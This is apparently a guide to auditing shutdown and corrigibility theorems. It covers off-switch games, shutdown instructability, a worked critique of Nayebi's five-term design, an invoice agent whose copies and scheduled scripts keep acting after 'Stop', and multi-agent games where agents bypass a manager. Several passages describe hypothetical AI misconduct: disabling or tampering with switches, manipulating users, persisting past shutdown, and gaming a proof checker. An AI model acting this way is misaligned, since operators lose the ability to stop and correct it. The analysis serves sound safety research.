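It would be natural to conclude that informing the human makes the assistant ask more often, but Garber and colleagues give a counterexample. There are now three equally likely versions, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, and two equally likely types of code:

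| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the person sees only the first digit of the version number, the assistant does best to ask every time, which yields 1 on average. If she sees the whole number, the assistant does best to run type A without asking and to ask only about type B. She then refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on the other two, and the average rises to 4/3. Her extra knowledge lets the pair avoid the one disastrous combination, type B on version 1.0, and run the code in every other case. This works only if the assistant never asks about type A, because she has to be able to infer type B from the question.

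Better communication can have the same effect. If the assistant can tell the human everything it has seen, always asking is optimal again. With a limited channel, however, one additional message can change the best strategy from always asking to almost never asking. A dashboard that gives operators a short summary of the agent's findings therefore may not make the agent more deferential.

Bypassing the switch in these examples raises the payoff for both sides, so one could argue that the assistant is right to do it. Garber and colleagues answer that a payoff function may leave out some of what people care about. They also say it is an open question how often such cases arise in practice, and their game lasts only one round. Still, the examples refute any general theorem that an agent with the human's goal will always defer to a rational human. A submission that reaches this conclusion must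 restrict what the agent knows or how it communicates, and the auditor should find that restriction. An agent that reads thousands of log files no operator will open probably violates it.

### What shutdown instructability requires

The off-switch game concerns whether the agent has a reason to wait. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, instead define how an agent must behave, and they include a condition on the human. In their model, the agent makes a decision, the human may request shutdown, and the agent decides how to respond. The agent and any agents it has built then either shut down or keep running, and the human ends up with some utility U, where 0 is a neutral result. Write H = 0 for a shutdown request and S = 0 for an actual shutdown. The agent's policy is "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

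- **Obedience.** If someone requests shutdown, the agent shuts down with certainty: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. The "do" means that the condition covers a request imposed from outside the model, so the agent cannot meet it just by making sure that nobody ever asks.
- **Vigilance.** The human requests shutdown whenever continuing has a lower expected utility than stopping, given what the human knows. The agent's policy must ensure this with probability 1.
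- **Caution.** Shutting down has an expected utility of at least 0.

Caution rules out agents that avoid shutdown by making it dangerous. Suppose an agent takes over a hospital's ventilators and removes the manual controls. Shutting it down would now be a disaster, so a vigilant human would not ask it to stop, and the agent could remain obedient without ever having to.

Carey and Everitt prove that a policy meeting all three conditions gives the human an expected utility of at least 0. If the human knows enough to see that continuing would be worse than stopping, they request shutdown and the agent obeys. In every other situation, continuing is on average at least as good as stopping. The human therefore does at least as well as if the agent always shut down, and the caution condition requires that always shutting down have an expected utility of at least 0.

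The paper's main example shows why obedience is not enough. A chatbot talks to someone for whom further conversation is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1. If the bot stops on request and does not manipulate the person, they leave when they should and get 0.5 on average. If it manipulates them into staying when they should leave and leaving when they should stay, the average falls to −0.5. The bot obeys every request in both cases, so a theorem about obedience alone would cover both.

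Vigilance is demanding because the human has to weigh continuing against stopping using the agent's actual policy, including what it will do later. Someone who knows very little can still be vigilant by always requesting shutdown, but the agent would then be useless. A human who knows more about the agent's plans can request shutdown less often while staying vigilant. Carey and Everitt also propose an algorithm that relies on vigilance and caution, but whether it is usable depends on how well those concepts can be approximated in practice.

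Shutdown instructability requires vigilance, which permits any number of unnecessary shutdown requests but no missed ones. In the off-switch game, the garden robot tolerates missed harms but starts to bypass its owner because of false alarms. If a submission uses the off-switch game to show that the agent will wait and then shutdown instructability to show that the result is beneficial, the operators have to keep both error rates low.

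Even then, the guarantee covers only the average. Suppose continuing is worth +10 in 99 cases out of 100 and −500 in the remaining one, and the human can't tell which case they are in. The average is +4.9, so a vigilant human need not intervene, and the policy counts as beneficial despite the occasional catastrophe. Operators who want an off switch mainly for rare disasters need a stronger property, or a utility function that gives such disasters more weight.

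### The Oversight Game

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the off-switch game to a series of decisions. At each step, the agent either acts on its own or asks, while the human either trusts it or oversees it. A human who oversees can replace the agent's action or shut the agent down. The main theorem is that if the agent gains by switching from asking to acting in some situation, the switch cannot make the human worse off. Like the theorem in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, it does not require the agent to be uncertain about what people want.

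The theorem relies instead on the structure of the rewards. The game must be a Markov potential game, meaning that a single function rises or falls by exactly as much as either player's expected reward whenever that player alone changes strategy. The human must also get no separate benefit from being asked. The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the human and the agent the same reward, but then the theorem is trivial, because whatever raises the agent's reward raises the human's by the same amount. Overman and Bayati also prove weaker versions for rewards that only roughly agree. If the two players' expected total rewards never differ by more than δ, the human is sure to gain only when the agent gains more than 2δ.

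Overman and Bayati model a human who can intervene only after the agent asks. They chose this restriction to study what makes an agent defer when people can't force it to. Because of this restriction, the theorem does not describe an off switch that works on an unwilling agent.

In tests on office-style tasks, a language model learned to ask in 99.4% of risky situations and 3.9% of safe ones. A second language model played the human, so these figures are weak evidence of how real operators would behave.

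### Questions for any deference theorem

The auditor can ask the system that supplied the proof each of these questions, then change the submitted model and check whether the theorem still holds. A useful answer gives a limit that someone can compare with the actual operators. All the models above have one agent and one human, so a deployment with several agents needs further checks.

| Question | Test |
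|---|---|
| Does the agent defer because of the human's judgment? | Replace the human with a coin toss. The proof should fail. |
| How many false alarms and missed harms can the human have? | Ask for two separate limits, and check whether they still hold if the worst mistakes come when the stakes are highest. |
| How uncertain must the agent be, and for how long? | Reduce the probability of a bad outcome to 0.01. The garden robot's gain from waiting falls from 2 to 0.05. |
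| What does it cost to ask? | Add a waiting cost of 0.1 to the case above. The garden robot stops waiting. |
| How else could the agent learn what the human wants? | Add a move that disables the switch and consults another source. With a 10% error rate, the garden robot prefers this if it costs less than 0.8. |
| What if the agent's beliefs or reward function are wrong? | Put a sign error in the agent's reward function, leave the human's values unchanged, and see which conclusions survive. |
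| What does the agent know that the human doesn't? | Try the file deletion example. A theorem that covers it cannot promise that an optimal agent always asks. |
| Can the agent influence the human's decision? | Add the manipulative chatbot. It should violate the theorem's conclusion even though it obeys every request. |
| Can the human stop an agent that doesn't ask? | Look for a shutdown path in the model that does not depend on the agent choosing to wait. |

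## A worked audit of a published corrigibility theorem

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, by Aran Nayebi, is a good subject for a practice audit. It sets out a complete shutdown design, with proofs written in ordinary mathematics rather than in a proof assistant. Nayebi posted the first version in July 2025, revised it that November, and published it in workshop proceedings in February 2026. One definition changed between versions, so an auditor has to record which version each finding concerns. The criticisms below come from a new reading of the paper, not from Nayebi or a published review.

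### The design and its main theorem

Nayebi uses a one-shot version of the partially observable off-switch game in which the agent can send messages. As usual in this game, the agent can act, wait for the human or switch itself off. Acting includes disabling the switch.

The agent maximizes a weighted sum of five terms. The weights in the last column are an example:

| Term | Value | Weight |
|---|---|---|
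| Deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for either other move | α₁ = 10 |
| Switch access | Minus the expected change in whether the switch works | α₂ = 7 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every message is true, otherwise −1 | α₃ = 6 |
| Low impact | Minus the average change in a list of other measures | α₄ = 5 |
| Task | The value of the outcome to the human, between −B and B | α₅ = 1 |

The weights must decrease down the list and meet three further conditions:

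α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₄ > (2B ÷ |c_min|) × α₅

c_min is the impact penalty closest to zero that the agent can incur. With B = 1 and c_min = −0.5, the example weights meet the conditions, since 10 > 9.5, 6 > 3.5 and 5 > 4. The conditions are meant to stop the agent from trading safety for task reward.

Theorem 1 makes five claims about every optimal policy:

1. The agent waits whenever it can.
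2. It leaves the predicted chance that the switch works unchanged.
3. It sends only true messages.
4. Its impact penalty is zero.
5. Within those limits, it does its task as well as possible.

### A switch that cannot fail

The second claim depends on what "the switch works" means. In the July version, Nayebi first defines a shutdown region. Writing f for the rule that gives the next state, the region is

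{ f(S, agent switches itself off), f(S, agent waits and human switches it off) : S is any state }

The switch works in state S if f(S, agent waits and human switches it off) is in the "shutdown region". But the region contains that outcome by definition, whatever it is. Suppose someone has glued the garden robot's button, so the robot fells the tree even though the owner presses it. The shutdown region then includes the state with the felled tree and the running robot, so the glued button counts as working.

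The switch therefore works in every state, so the switch-access term is always zero and the second claim is vacuously true of every policy, including one that always disables the switch. The absence of α₂ from the weight conditions is a clue, since a term that the agent had to trade off against the others would normally need its own condition.

The July appendix does not rescue the clause. Its argument is that an optimal agent always waits and that waiting never disables the switch.

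Nayebi's proceedings version corrects the definition. Every state now specifies whether the agent is on or off, and the shutdown region contains only states where it is off. The glued button does not meet the new definition, so the second claim now rules something out.

The claim also needs a better proof, because the sentence about waiting is false in some models. Suppose the robot asks to dig a trench, the owner agrees, and the spade cuts the switch's cable. The robot waited for approval, but the switch no longer works and the switch-access term is −1. The claim needs the assumption that no approved action affects the switch. The proceedings version omits the proof of Theorem 1 and refers readers to the longer version, so an auditor should check that the proof there matches the repaired definition.

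The first claim holds. If the agent waits instead of acting and sends the same message, it gains 20 from the deference term and loses at most 14 (7 from switch access, 5 from impact and 2 from the task). The same calculation works for any weights that meet Nayebi's conditions.

The repaired term still has a side effect. It compares the switch's state with what it would have been if the agent had done nothing, and it penalizes a difference in either direction. If rust is about to break the switch and the owner approves a repair, the robot loses 7 for making it. Nayebi intends the term to preserve access to shutdown, not increase it, but an operator who reads only the name "switch-access preservation" would probably expect the term to encourage the repair.

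### Rewarding the move called "wait"

The agent defers because the largest term in its utility function rewards the move labeled "wait". The human's judgment plays no part, so the agent would wait just as reliably for someone who chose at random or had very poor judgment. In a talk in January 2026, Nayebi presented this independence from the human's behavior as a strength of the result. One advantage is that the owner can raise any number of false alarms without giving the robot a reason to bypass her. Another is that the agent waits even in the file deletion example, where an assistant with exactly the human's goal would sometimes act without asking.

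However, a proof that an agent will make a heavily rewarded move is only as useful as the definition of that move. For a real system, "wait" has to mean at least the following:

- No part of the action happens before the human replies.
- The request reaches someone who can refuse it, and it describes what the agent will actually do.
- Silence does not count as approval.
- A refusal stops the agent and anything it has already started.

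In the July version, Nayebi suggests measuring a language model's deference by the probability it gives to the token that ends its output. A coding assistant can end its message while a script it launched earlier keeps running, so it could score well on this measure without actually waiting. The proceedings version omits the suggestion.

The action set obscures a related problem by treating disabling the switch and acting as a single move, so the agent cannot disable the switch and then ask for permission. A real agent could do both, and the deference term would give it full reward for asking. The switch-access term would at least penalize disabling the switch under the repaired definition, but not under the July definition.

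The model also assumes that a refusal has its intended effect. Nayebi derives a benefit to the human by showing that the agent is shutdown instructable, which requires that a refusal always leads to the shutdown region. The July definition makes this true automatically. Under the repaired definition, it holds only if the switch already works in every starting state. The task term doesn't test whether the switch works, because it counts the value of stopping after any refusal, even if the robot keeps going.

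### Talking the owner into a shutdown

Soares and colleagues' third desideratum is that the agent has no incentive to cause its own shutdown. Nayebi relies on truthfulness and low impact to meet it, but the low-impact term can create that incentive.

Suppose the garden robot wants permission to fell a tree, and felling it is worth 1 to the owner. The impact list has two measures: whether the switch works and whether the tree is standing. Felling the tree changes one of the two, so the penalty is 0.5. The robot also knows that the tree is eighty years old. If it mentions this, the owner will hesitate and switch it off, even though she would be better off without the tree.

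| Robot's message | Owner's reply | Deference and truthfulness | Impact | Task | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Allows the felling | 16 | −2.5 | 1 | 14.5 |
| "The tree is eighty years old" | Switches the robot off | 16 | 0 | 0 | 16 |

The robot gets itself switched off by mentioning the tree's age. Every claim in Theorem 1 holds for this robot, because it waits, tells the truth, leaves the switch alone and has no impact. The third weight condition guarantees the result, since it makes avoiding any impact worth more than the task could ever be. Nayebi correctly notes that the low-impact term blocks true but misleading statements that lead to irreversible outcomes, but the term also rewards such statements when they lead to a shutdown.

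The fourth claim is false if the owner would allow the felling whatever the robot told her, because every message then leads to the tree falling and a penalty of 0.5. The July proof replaces any message that has an impact with a true one that has none, but doesn't show that such a message exists.

### The error bound

A trained agent will not have exactly these terms, so Theorem 2 bounds the probability of failure when they are slightly wrong. "Failure" means that the agent does not wait, lies, or incurs an impact penalty. There are two kinds of error. The model error, ε_model, is the largest difference between the learned utility and the true one in any history, where a history is a full record of one round. The planning error, ε_ctrl, is how far the agent falls short of the best achievable expected utility. The theorem combines them as

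ε = ε_ctrl + 4ε_model

Each kind of failure also has a margin, which is the least utility the agent would gain by correcting it:

- Not waiting: 2α₁ − 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅ = 20 − 12 − 5 − 2 = 1
- Lying: 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅ = 12 − 5 − 2 = 5
- Impact: |c_min| × α₄ − 2Bα₅ = 2.5 − 2 = 0.5

An agent that fails with probability P gives up at least P times the margin, and the errors limit how much it can give up. So P is at most ε divided by the margin. Adding the three kinds of failure gives

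probability of failure ≤ (1/1 + 1/5 + 1/0.5) × ε = 3.2ε

If both errors are 0.01, ε is 0.05 and the bound is 16%, of which 10 percentage points come from impact. If the model error rises to 0.1, the bound is at least 128%, so the theorem guarantees nothing, because no probability exceeds 100%.

A model error of 0.01 is also harder to achieve than it looks. The five weights add up to 29, so if every term, each ranging from −1 to 1 or from −1 to 0, were off by the same amount, that amount could be at most about 0.00034. Multiplying all the weights by 100 would not help, because it would increase the error and the margins by the same factor.

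The harder problem is that the model error is a maximum over all histories, which nobody can measure by testing. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, there are 10⁶⁰ possible 20-word messages, before counting what the agent and the human might have seen. A million tests without a large error show that such errors are rare in the kind of case tested, but they don't limit how large an untested error could be. The agent also chooses its own moves and messages, so if the learned utility is much too high for some strange message, training may push the agent toward it. In his talk, Nayebi lists the inevitability of reward hacking in large state spaces as a finding of his other research, which makes it hard to expect that the error will be small in every history.

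The abstract describes a weaker requirement than the theorem imposes. It refers to terms learned to a given mean-squared error, which is an average. A learned utility that is off by 10 in one of 10,000 equally common histories, and exact in the rest, has a mean-squared error of 0.01 but a maximum error of 10.

The planning error has a different flaw. Theorem 2 measures it against the true utility, which nobody can observe directly. Anyone who knew the planning error measured this way would not need the model error, and the bound would fall to 3.2 × 0.01, or 3.2%. A developer is more likely to know how well the agent plans according to its learned utility. Redoing the proof with that quantity gives an error term of ε_ctrl + 2ε_model, so the bound for two errors of 0.01 is 9.6%. This bound is tighter and more usable than Nayebi's, which is still valid.

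### More than one round

Theorem 3 extends the result to several rounds and to agents that create other agents, which inherit the same five terms. It applies to a very narrow set of agents, because each margin must exceed

2 × (α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅) × γ ÷ (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor, the weight that the agent gives to a reward one round ahead. The impact margin is always less than α₄, and the sum in brackets is always more than 4α₄. The condition can therefore hold only if γ is below 1/9. With the example weights, γ must be below about 0.0085, so the agent cares almost entirely about the current round. In the July appendix, Nayebi suggests clipping rewards when γ is large, but the theorem's statement does not include this step.

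The bound also grows quickly with the number of rounds. With the example weights, both errors set to 0.01, and γ set to 0.005, it is about 65 for only two rounds.

The guarantee of a net benefit to the human over several rounds is weaker still. It requires the worst expected task value in any safe history to be at least B, which is the most the task can ever be worth, so the worst case would have to be as good as the best. Even then, the formula allows no error. The proceedings version keeps both conditions.

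Theorem 3 also bounds the loss of human control, which Nayebi represents as a number from 0 to 1. Over ten rounds without a failure, the probability that this number ever exceeds 0.9 is at most 96%. The bound is valid but too weak to give an operator much reassurance.

### What the paper contributes

The separate terms are useful even though some of the definitions need work. An auditor can examine deference, switch access and truthfulness one at a time, which would be much harder if a single learned score combined them. Developers could also test each term on its own to see which fails.

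Nayebi motivates this separation with a result about agents that maximize a single reward. The agent's world contains an off action that gives zero reward from then on, a tampering action that permanently replaces the reward with a value more than twice its normal maximum, and catastrophic states that wrongly receive positive reward. Such an agent resists shutdown whenever continuing is worth more, and it always tampers if it can. It will also pass through a catastrophe if that is the only way to a large enough reward. No single reward meets all five desiderata in every world of this kind.

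The five-term design is itself a single number, a weighted sum. Nayebi answers that the weights make the safety terms dominate the task. The weights can do this, but an agent maximizing the sum would still tamper if its model contained an action that replaced the whole sum with a value more than twice as large. The proceedings version adds an impact measure that penalizes changes to the agent's terms or weights, but that penalty is part of the same sum, so a large enough reward for tampering would outweigh it.

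Nayebi also separates corrigibility from benefit. If acting is worth −2, stopping is worth −1, and a careless human approves everything, a perfectly deferential agent will act and the outcome will be worth −2. An agent that disables its off switch and does something helpful is beneficial but not corrigible. A proof of deference is therefore not evidence that the operators will make good decisions.

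Another result concerns agents that an attacker has modified. No program can correctly decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. For any computer program, one can build an agent that misbehaves only if that program halts, so a perfect safety checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. It may still be possible to prove that a particular agent is safe, but this result is a good reason to distrust a tool that claims to certify every agent.

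Nayebi proposes checking a limited number of steps instead, and claims that a randomized test can do this efficiently. Repeated tests can show that violations are rare, but his definition of safety requires their probability to be exactly zero. An agent that misbehaves only on one secret 100-bit input would almost certainly pass a million random tests. Deciding whether any such input exists is at least as hard as Boolean satisfiability, a logic problem with no known efficient solution.

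Nayebi's account of the work became more cautious. The July version calls the framework implementable and describes the remaining challenge as ordinary machine learning, mainly collecting enough data and generalizing from it. The proceedings version drops "implementable" and adds that the results are not a ready-made solution for current language models. It leaves methods for learning the five terms to future work, and proposes rounding small impact penalties up to keep c_min from getting too close to zero. The talk adds that the acceptable failure probability depends on the deployment.

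### What a proof checker would have flagged

A proof assistant such as Lean would have rejected two of these steps. One replaces a message with another that has no impact, without proving that such a message exists. The other assumes without proof that waiting never disables the switch under the repaired definition.

The kernel would not have caught the other problems with the design. It would accept a vacuous clause, a reward for a move called "wait", or a robot that persuades its owner to shut it down. It would also accept the loose error bound, because the bound is true, and a theorem about several rounds whose conditions almost no agent can meet.

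The switch clause is the most awkward case because repairing the definition makes its proof step fail. The July definition makes the switch-access term zero by construction, so Lean would accept the step with hardly any proof. An AI system working only to make the file compile could therefore "fix" the error by restoring the broken definition.

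## Comparing the model with the deployed environment

The correspondence claim is that the built machine and its surroundings behave as the formal model describes. It requires that each important symbol in the theorem, such as "press", "off" or "wait", stand for the real event that the operators care about, and that the deployed system have no relevant action or causal route that the model lacks.

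Kang and Kim call the definitions that tie each symbol to a fact about the world the "schema". For a sandbox, the schema fixes which channels count as inputs and which events count as an escape. A proof assistant can check neither choice, and each deployed system needs its own test of the schema. Kang and Kim interpret the July 2026 failure of OpenAI's sandbox as a failure of the schema.

### A check in four steps

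1. List every symbol in the theorem and its definitions, including those that seem too obvious to define.
2. For each symbol, name the real event it stands for, precisely enough that two engineers watching the system would agree on whether it had happened.
3. List the routes that the model leaves out. These include other ways of causing the event, and ways for the symbol and the event to come apart.
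4. Test each route on the deployed system or a safe copy of it. If the route exists, either add it to the model and redo the proof, or block it in the machine.

The third step is the hardest, because a reviewer can rarely be sure that the list is complete. Kang and Kim discuss this problem for sandboxes. If the paths out of a sandbox are few enough to list, engineers can check them all, and the remaining risk is that the list does not match the deployed system. If nobody can list them, "every path goes through the monitor" is another claim that tests cannot establish. This is a good reason to give an agent few connections to the outside world, since a reviewer can examine one network connection much more thoroughly than general internet access.

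### An "off" that stops one process

Suppose a company wants an agent to pay its invoices. According to the theorem, the agent is off one step after a press and takes no actions while off. The agent runs as a process on the company's server, and a manager can end it by clicking "Stop" on a dashboard.

To do its job, the agent has scheduled a script that pays approved invoices at 2 a.m. every night and started three copies of itself on other machines to work through a backlog. The manager clicks "Stop" at 5 p.m., and the main process ends within a second. The copies keep working, and the script pays the invoices at 2 a.m.

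Whether the theorem is true of this system depends on what "off" means. If it means that the main process has ended, the theorem is true but irrelevant to the 2 a.m. payments. If it means that nothing the agent started can still act, the theorem would cover the payments but is false. A reviewer could easily use the first meaning when checking the theorem and the second when deciding whether to rely on it.

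An agent with an indifference correction ranks its actions by how well they turn out if nobody presses the button, so it will schedule the script if that saves even a little time, whether or not it has a motive to avoid shutdown. A clause about other agents it builds might cover the copies, but probably not a ten-line payment script.

The table applies the four steps to this agent.

| Symbol | Intended event | Routes the model may lack | Test |
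|---|---|---|---|
| Press | The manager clicks "Stop" | The click waits in a queue, or goes to the agent's old server after a move | Click "Stop" during a network failure and after a move |
| Off | Nothing the agent started can still act | Copies, scheduled jobs, a service that restarts stopped programs, payments already sent to the bank | Let the agent work for a week, click "Stop", then inspect every machine, schedule and account it could use |
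| Wait | No payment leaves before the manager replies | A time limit that turns silence into approval, or a script that pays while the main process waits | Leave a request unanswered past every time limit |
| Action set | The agent can only pay or ask | Any other command that the agent's account has permission to run | List the account's permissions, and repeat after every update |

Watching the system after a stop is useful, but a month of observation would not reveal a job scheduled for next year. So the reviewer should also read the list of scheduled jobs.

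The company could repair the model by adding copies and scheduled jobs, but it would then have to prove that pressing "Stop" stops all of them. Alternatively, it could change the machine so that every payment needs a key from a central service, and make the "Stop" button cancel that key. Copies and scripts might keep running, but they could not pay anyone. The reviewer would then mainly need to investigate whether anything can pay without the key. This repair narrows the meaning of "off", because a copy could still send emails. If the key controls only payments, the theorem should therefore use "makes no payments" instead.

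### Where verified software has failed

Engineers know this gap from ordinary software. One of the best-known verified programs is seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's memory and hardware, not a proof assistant's kernel). Klein and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, proved that the kernel's C code does what its specification requires. They also stated their assumptions, including that the compiler, the hand-written assembly code and the hardware work correctly.

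These assumptions are useful because each is about something an engineer can examine. A shutdown submission could include a similar list. For the invoice agent, it might contain "no payment can leave without the key", "the key service receives every click within a second" and "the agent's account cannot create new keys".

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) found 16 bugs in three systems that run across several computers and have machine-checked proofs. Some crashed servers or gave clients wrong results. None was in the verified protocols, which is good evidence that the proofs worked. Most were where verified code met unverified code, such as the layer that passes messages to the operating system, and the others were in specifications and verification tools.

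Three research systems are too few to estimate a failure rate for shutdown designs, but the study suggests where a reviewer should look first. For the invoice agent, the equivalent places are the scheduler, the connection to the bank, and the link between the dashboard and the process.

### The dispute over a known button event

Researchers disagree about how much a proof shows if its model simply includes a variable for the button press. One exchange concerned Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of the paper by Soares and colleagues, had not yet read Holtman's paper, but he thought its abstract made very large claims and said he would be very surprised if the paper fulfilled them.

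Alex Turner, who studies why AI agents might seek power, agreed after reading about six pages. He suspected that the result covered only a known environment and an agent whose concepts the designers already understand well enough to point to "the button was pressed" in its world model. He said that nobody knows how to do this robustly and that the paper should state the assumption. He also objected to calling an agent corrigible when the proof establishes a formal property that might match corrigible behavior in some situations. In his own work, he writes "POWER" in capitals to distinguish the formal quantity from the ordinary idea.

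Holtman replied that the abstract does limit the result to universes without hostile forces, and that the paper explores such conditions at length. He said he had used "corrigible" as shorthand for six defined properties, which is normal in mathematical writing. He thought his critics expected a proof that removes all risk, which nobody can supply, while he was offering a way to reduce it. As for the button, he said engineers routinely get AI systems to recognize simple on/off signals, even when those systems learn their world models.

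Turner replied that an agent that receives only a 0 or a 1 from the button cannot tell whether a person pressed it or a rock fell on it. Holtman said that his design does not try to make this distinction, because any press should stop the agent. He did not trust a learned detector to tell people from rocks in every emergency, and he accepted the risk of an occasional accidental stop.

This is a good answer to the rock example. A signal on a wire is much easier to identify than a human intention, so Holtman's choice makes the correspondence claim easier to check. But it doesn't help when a person presses the button and no signal arrives. If the agent has glued the button in place, no press has happened under the theorem's definition. A reviewer who accepts this definition therefore needs separate evidence about everything between the person's finger and the signal.

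They also disagreed about how to deal with unfamiliar situations. Holtman suggested testing an agent under the conditions it will face and then keeping those conditions from changing. Turner replied that people might not survive such tests of a very capable agent, and that nobody can stop the world from changing. Holtman gave the example of an agent confined to a paperclip factory. Physical barriers, human overseers with a kill switch, and features of the agent's design would each make it less likely to leave. The operators would also keep radically new technology out of the factory. He advised against building an agent that redesigns its whole reasoning system, unless there are major breakthroughs first.

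Turner's objection can be answered fairly well for a factory robot whose stop signal cuts the power to its motors. It is much stronger for an agent that works across the internet, where the operators cannot hold conditions fixed and copies of the agent may keep running even after it correctly receives the signal.

### Two ways to bring model and machine together

Holtman had already written about this gap before the exchange, in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020), which emphasizes that any proof holds only inside a model. The paper replaces the stop button with an input terminal through which people can give the agent a new reward function, including one that makes it switch itself off. It proves that the agent is indifferent to who or what controls the terminal's future signals.

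The term "signals" is easy to misread. The signals are digital copies inside the computer that runs the agent. The physical terminal is part of the rest of the world, so the agent may still take it apart for spare parts. The theorem also requires that changing a signal affects the rest of the world only through the agent's actions. Holtman finds this condition surprisingly difficult to express in plain language or relate to physical events, and says this raises doubts about whether the modeled agent corresponds closely to anything people can build. A reviewer of an AI-written proof should expect similar difficulties.

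One way to narrow the gap is to make the model more realistic. Holtman replaces an agent that knows how its world works with one that learns, plans a limited number of steps ahead, and needs only finite memory and computing power. This agent satisfies the indifference property from the moment it is switched on, even if the terminal's signals affect the rest of the world. The property concerns the agent's internal calculations, so it does not depend on accurate predictions. An agent that has just started learning can't reliably predict what its actions will do, so it couldn't be guaranteed to satisfy a property such as "never breaks a vase" from the start. But a theorem about internal calculations guarantees less about what happens in the world.

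The other way is to make the machine more like the model. Holtman's proofs cover every possible environment, but they treat the computer running the agent as a mathematical object that nothing can damage. A real computer can lose power, and the agent could use a robot to tamper with it. Holtman's example design puts the computer in a separate building with five meters of mostly empty space around it. Sensors alert people if anything enters that space, and the agent's reward function includes a penalty for entering. A backup power supply keeps the computer running long enough to complete a safe shutdown.

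The theorem does not determine whether five meters is enough. Holtman compares this choice with bridge building, where a designer might divide the strength of steel by a safety factor of 3. The factor has to cover variations in the steel, which the manufacturer can measure, as well as extreme weather and dangerous oscillations, which are much harder to predict.

The penalty works only if the agent expects to incur it. In one of Holtman's thought experiments, the agent paints pink polka dots on a robot. The agent has never seen such a robot near the computer, and it wrongly predicts only a 0.027% chance per time step that the robot will trigger the penalty. The agent sends the robot in to falsify the production count. The sensors detect the robot, but the agent does not correct its prediction in time. The tampering corrupts the agent's software, which then makes the factory explode.

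Holtman considers this chain of errors unlikely, and engineers could use simulations to estimate its probability. It would be harder to estimate the chance that the agent makes an ordinary-looking improvement to the factory's equipment that later causes an explosion. The indifference theorem does not cover either mistake.

### One more reaction, or one more agent

A small addition to the world model can reverse a theorem's practical conclusion. In the car factory where the public votes to end petrol production, the corrected agent did not lobby. Holtman then extended the model so that if the agent keeps building petrol cars after the change, people disable its petrol equipment, normally after three steps. With this addition, the agent again had a reason to lobby.

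The compensation caused this because it depends on what an agent that ignored the change would have earned. People would disable that imagined agent's equipment, so an early change reduces the compensation, and the real agent gains by delaying the change. In the simulations, the agent lobbied when each act of lobbying could delay the change by between 0.4 and 0.8 steps, but not when it could delay it by 0.3 steps or less, or by 1 step or more. Testing only a weak agent and a strong one would have missed the problem. The indifference theorem remained true, because it does not rule out lobbying.

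Adding a second agent can have a similar effect on deference. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) describes a firm with two advertising campaigns, each controlled by a different agent. An agent can launch its campaign without permission, wait for the marketing manager's decision, or cancel the campaign. The manager knows what each campaign is worth but sometimes makes mistakes, and her approvals follow the curve from the off-switch game with β = 1.

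Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48, both with a variance of 1. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, so their total value is 0.4 times the first campaign's value plus 0.6 times the second's.

An agent on its own waits if the size of its expected value is at most σ² ÷ 2β, which is 0.5 here. Since 0.48 is just below this limit, each agent would wait if the other had canceled its campaign. It expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from launching. With both campaigns still possible, the expected values are as follows, with the first agent's estimate before the second's:

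| | Second agent launches | Second agent waits |
|---|---|---|
| First agent launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| First agent waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

If both wait, the first agent can raise its expected value from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching. The second agent then does better to launch too, which raises its expected value from 0.03 to 0.10. Once both launch, neither gains by changing only its own move. No other combination of definite moves has this property, so this is the game's only pure Nash equilibrium. Both agents bypass the manager, and both expect less than if they had both waited. Each launches because waiting would let the manager run only the other agent's campaign, which the waiting agent expects to be harmful.

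Agrawal and colleagues give a test that an auditor can apply without working out the whole table. Assume that the other agent will act, calculate how much this agent's action would add, and apply the single-agent limit to that amount. For the first advertising agent, the addition is

(0.4 × first campaign + 0.6 × second campaign) − second campaign = 0.4 × (first campaign − second campaign)

Its expected value is 0.4 × (0.48 + 0.48) = 0.384. Its variance is 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32, so the limit is 0.16. The expected value is well above the limit, so the agent will not wait if it expects the other to launch.

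Agrawal and colleagues prove that if the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values, agents that wait on their own also wait as a group. Even a fixed bonus for acting together can break this result. With a limit of 0.5, an agent that expects its own action to add 0.4 would wait, but a bonus of 0.15 raises the expected addition to 0.55, so it would act.

In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues describe two nations whose AI systems respond to a cyber threat. Each nation gets 6 if both systems wait for human approval and 3 if both act without it. If only one acts, its nation gets 4 and the other gets 2. Each system's best choice is to do what the other does, so whether it defers depends on what it expects the other to do. A model with one agent cannot represent this.

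These examples are simple, and the advertising agents were already close to the point where they would stop waiting. The agents also choose simultaneously and cannot communicate, though Agrawal and colleagues note that communication could make the problem better or worse. They report the same kind of failure with several other ways of combining the two actions' values. An operator who has audited one agent and then starts a second copy should therefore add the copy to the model and check the theorem again.

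## Comparing the theorem's agent with the trained system

The agent in a shutdown theorem maximizes its utility function by definition, but developers can't type a utility function into a modern AI system. They write code that calculates a reward, run a neural network through many situations, and adjust its weights so that actions that earned more reward become more likely. The resulting network did well in training, but it may not contain the utility function or use anything like it to choose actions.

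Hudson gives this gap as one reason for wanting correctable agents, because an agent can learn the wrong goal even when its developers specified the right one. Likewise, an agent trained to follow a shutdown design can learn something other than the design its developers specified.

### Three claims about a trained system

Saying that a trained agent "has" the utility function in a theorem could mean any of three things. In the table, a policy is a rule that determines the agent's action in every situation.

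| Claim | How to check it | Can a proof cover it today? |
|---|---|---|
| The reward code matches the formula in the theorem | Read, test or verify the code | Yes, if the code is short and has no learned parts |
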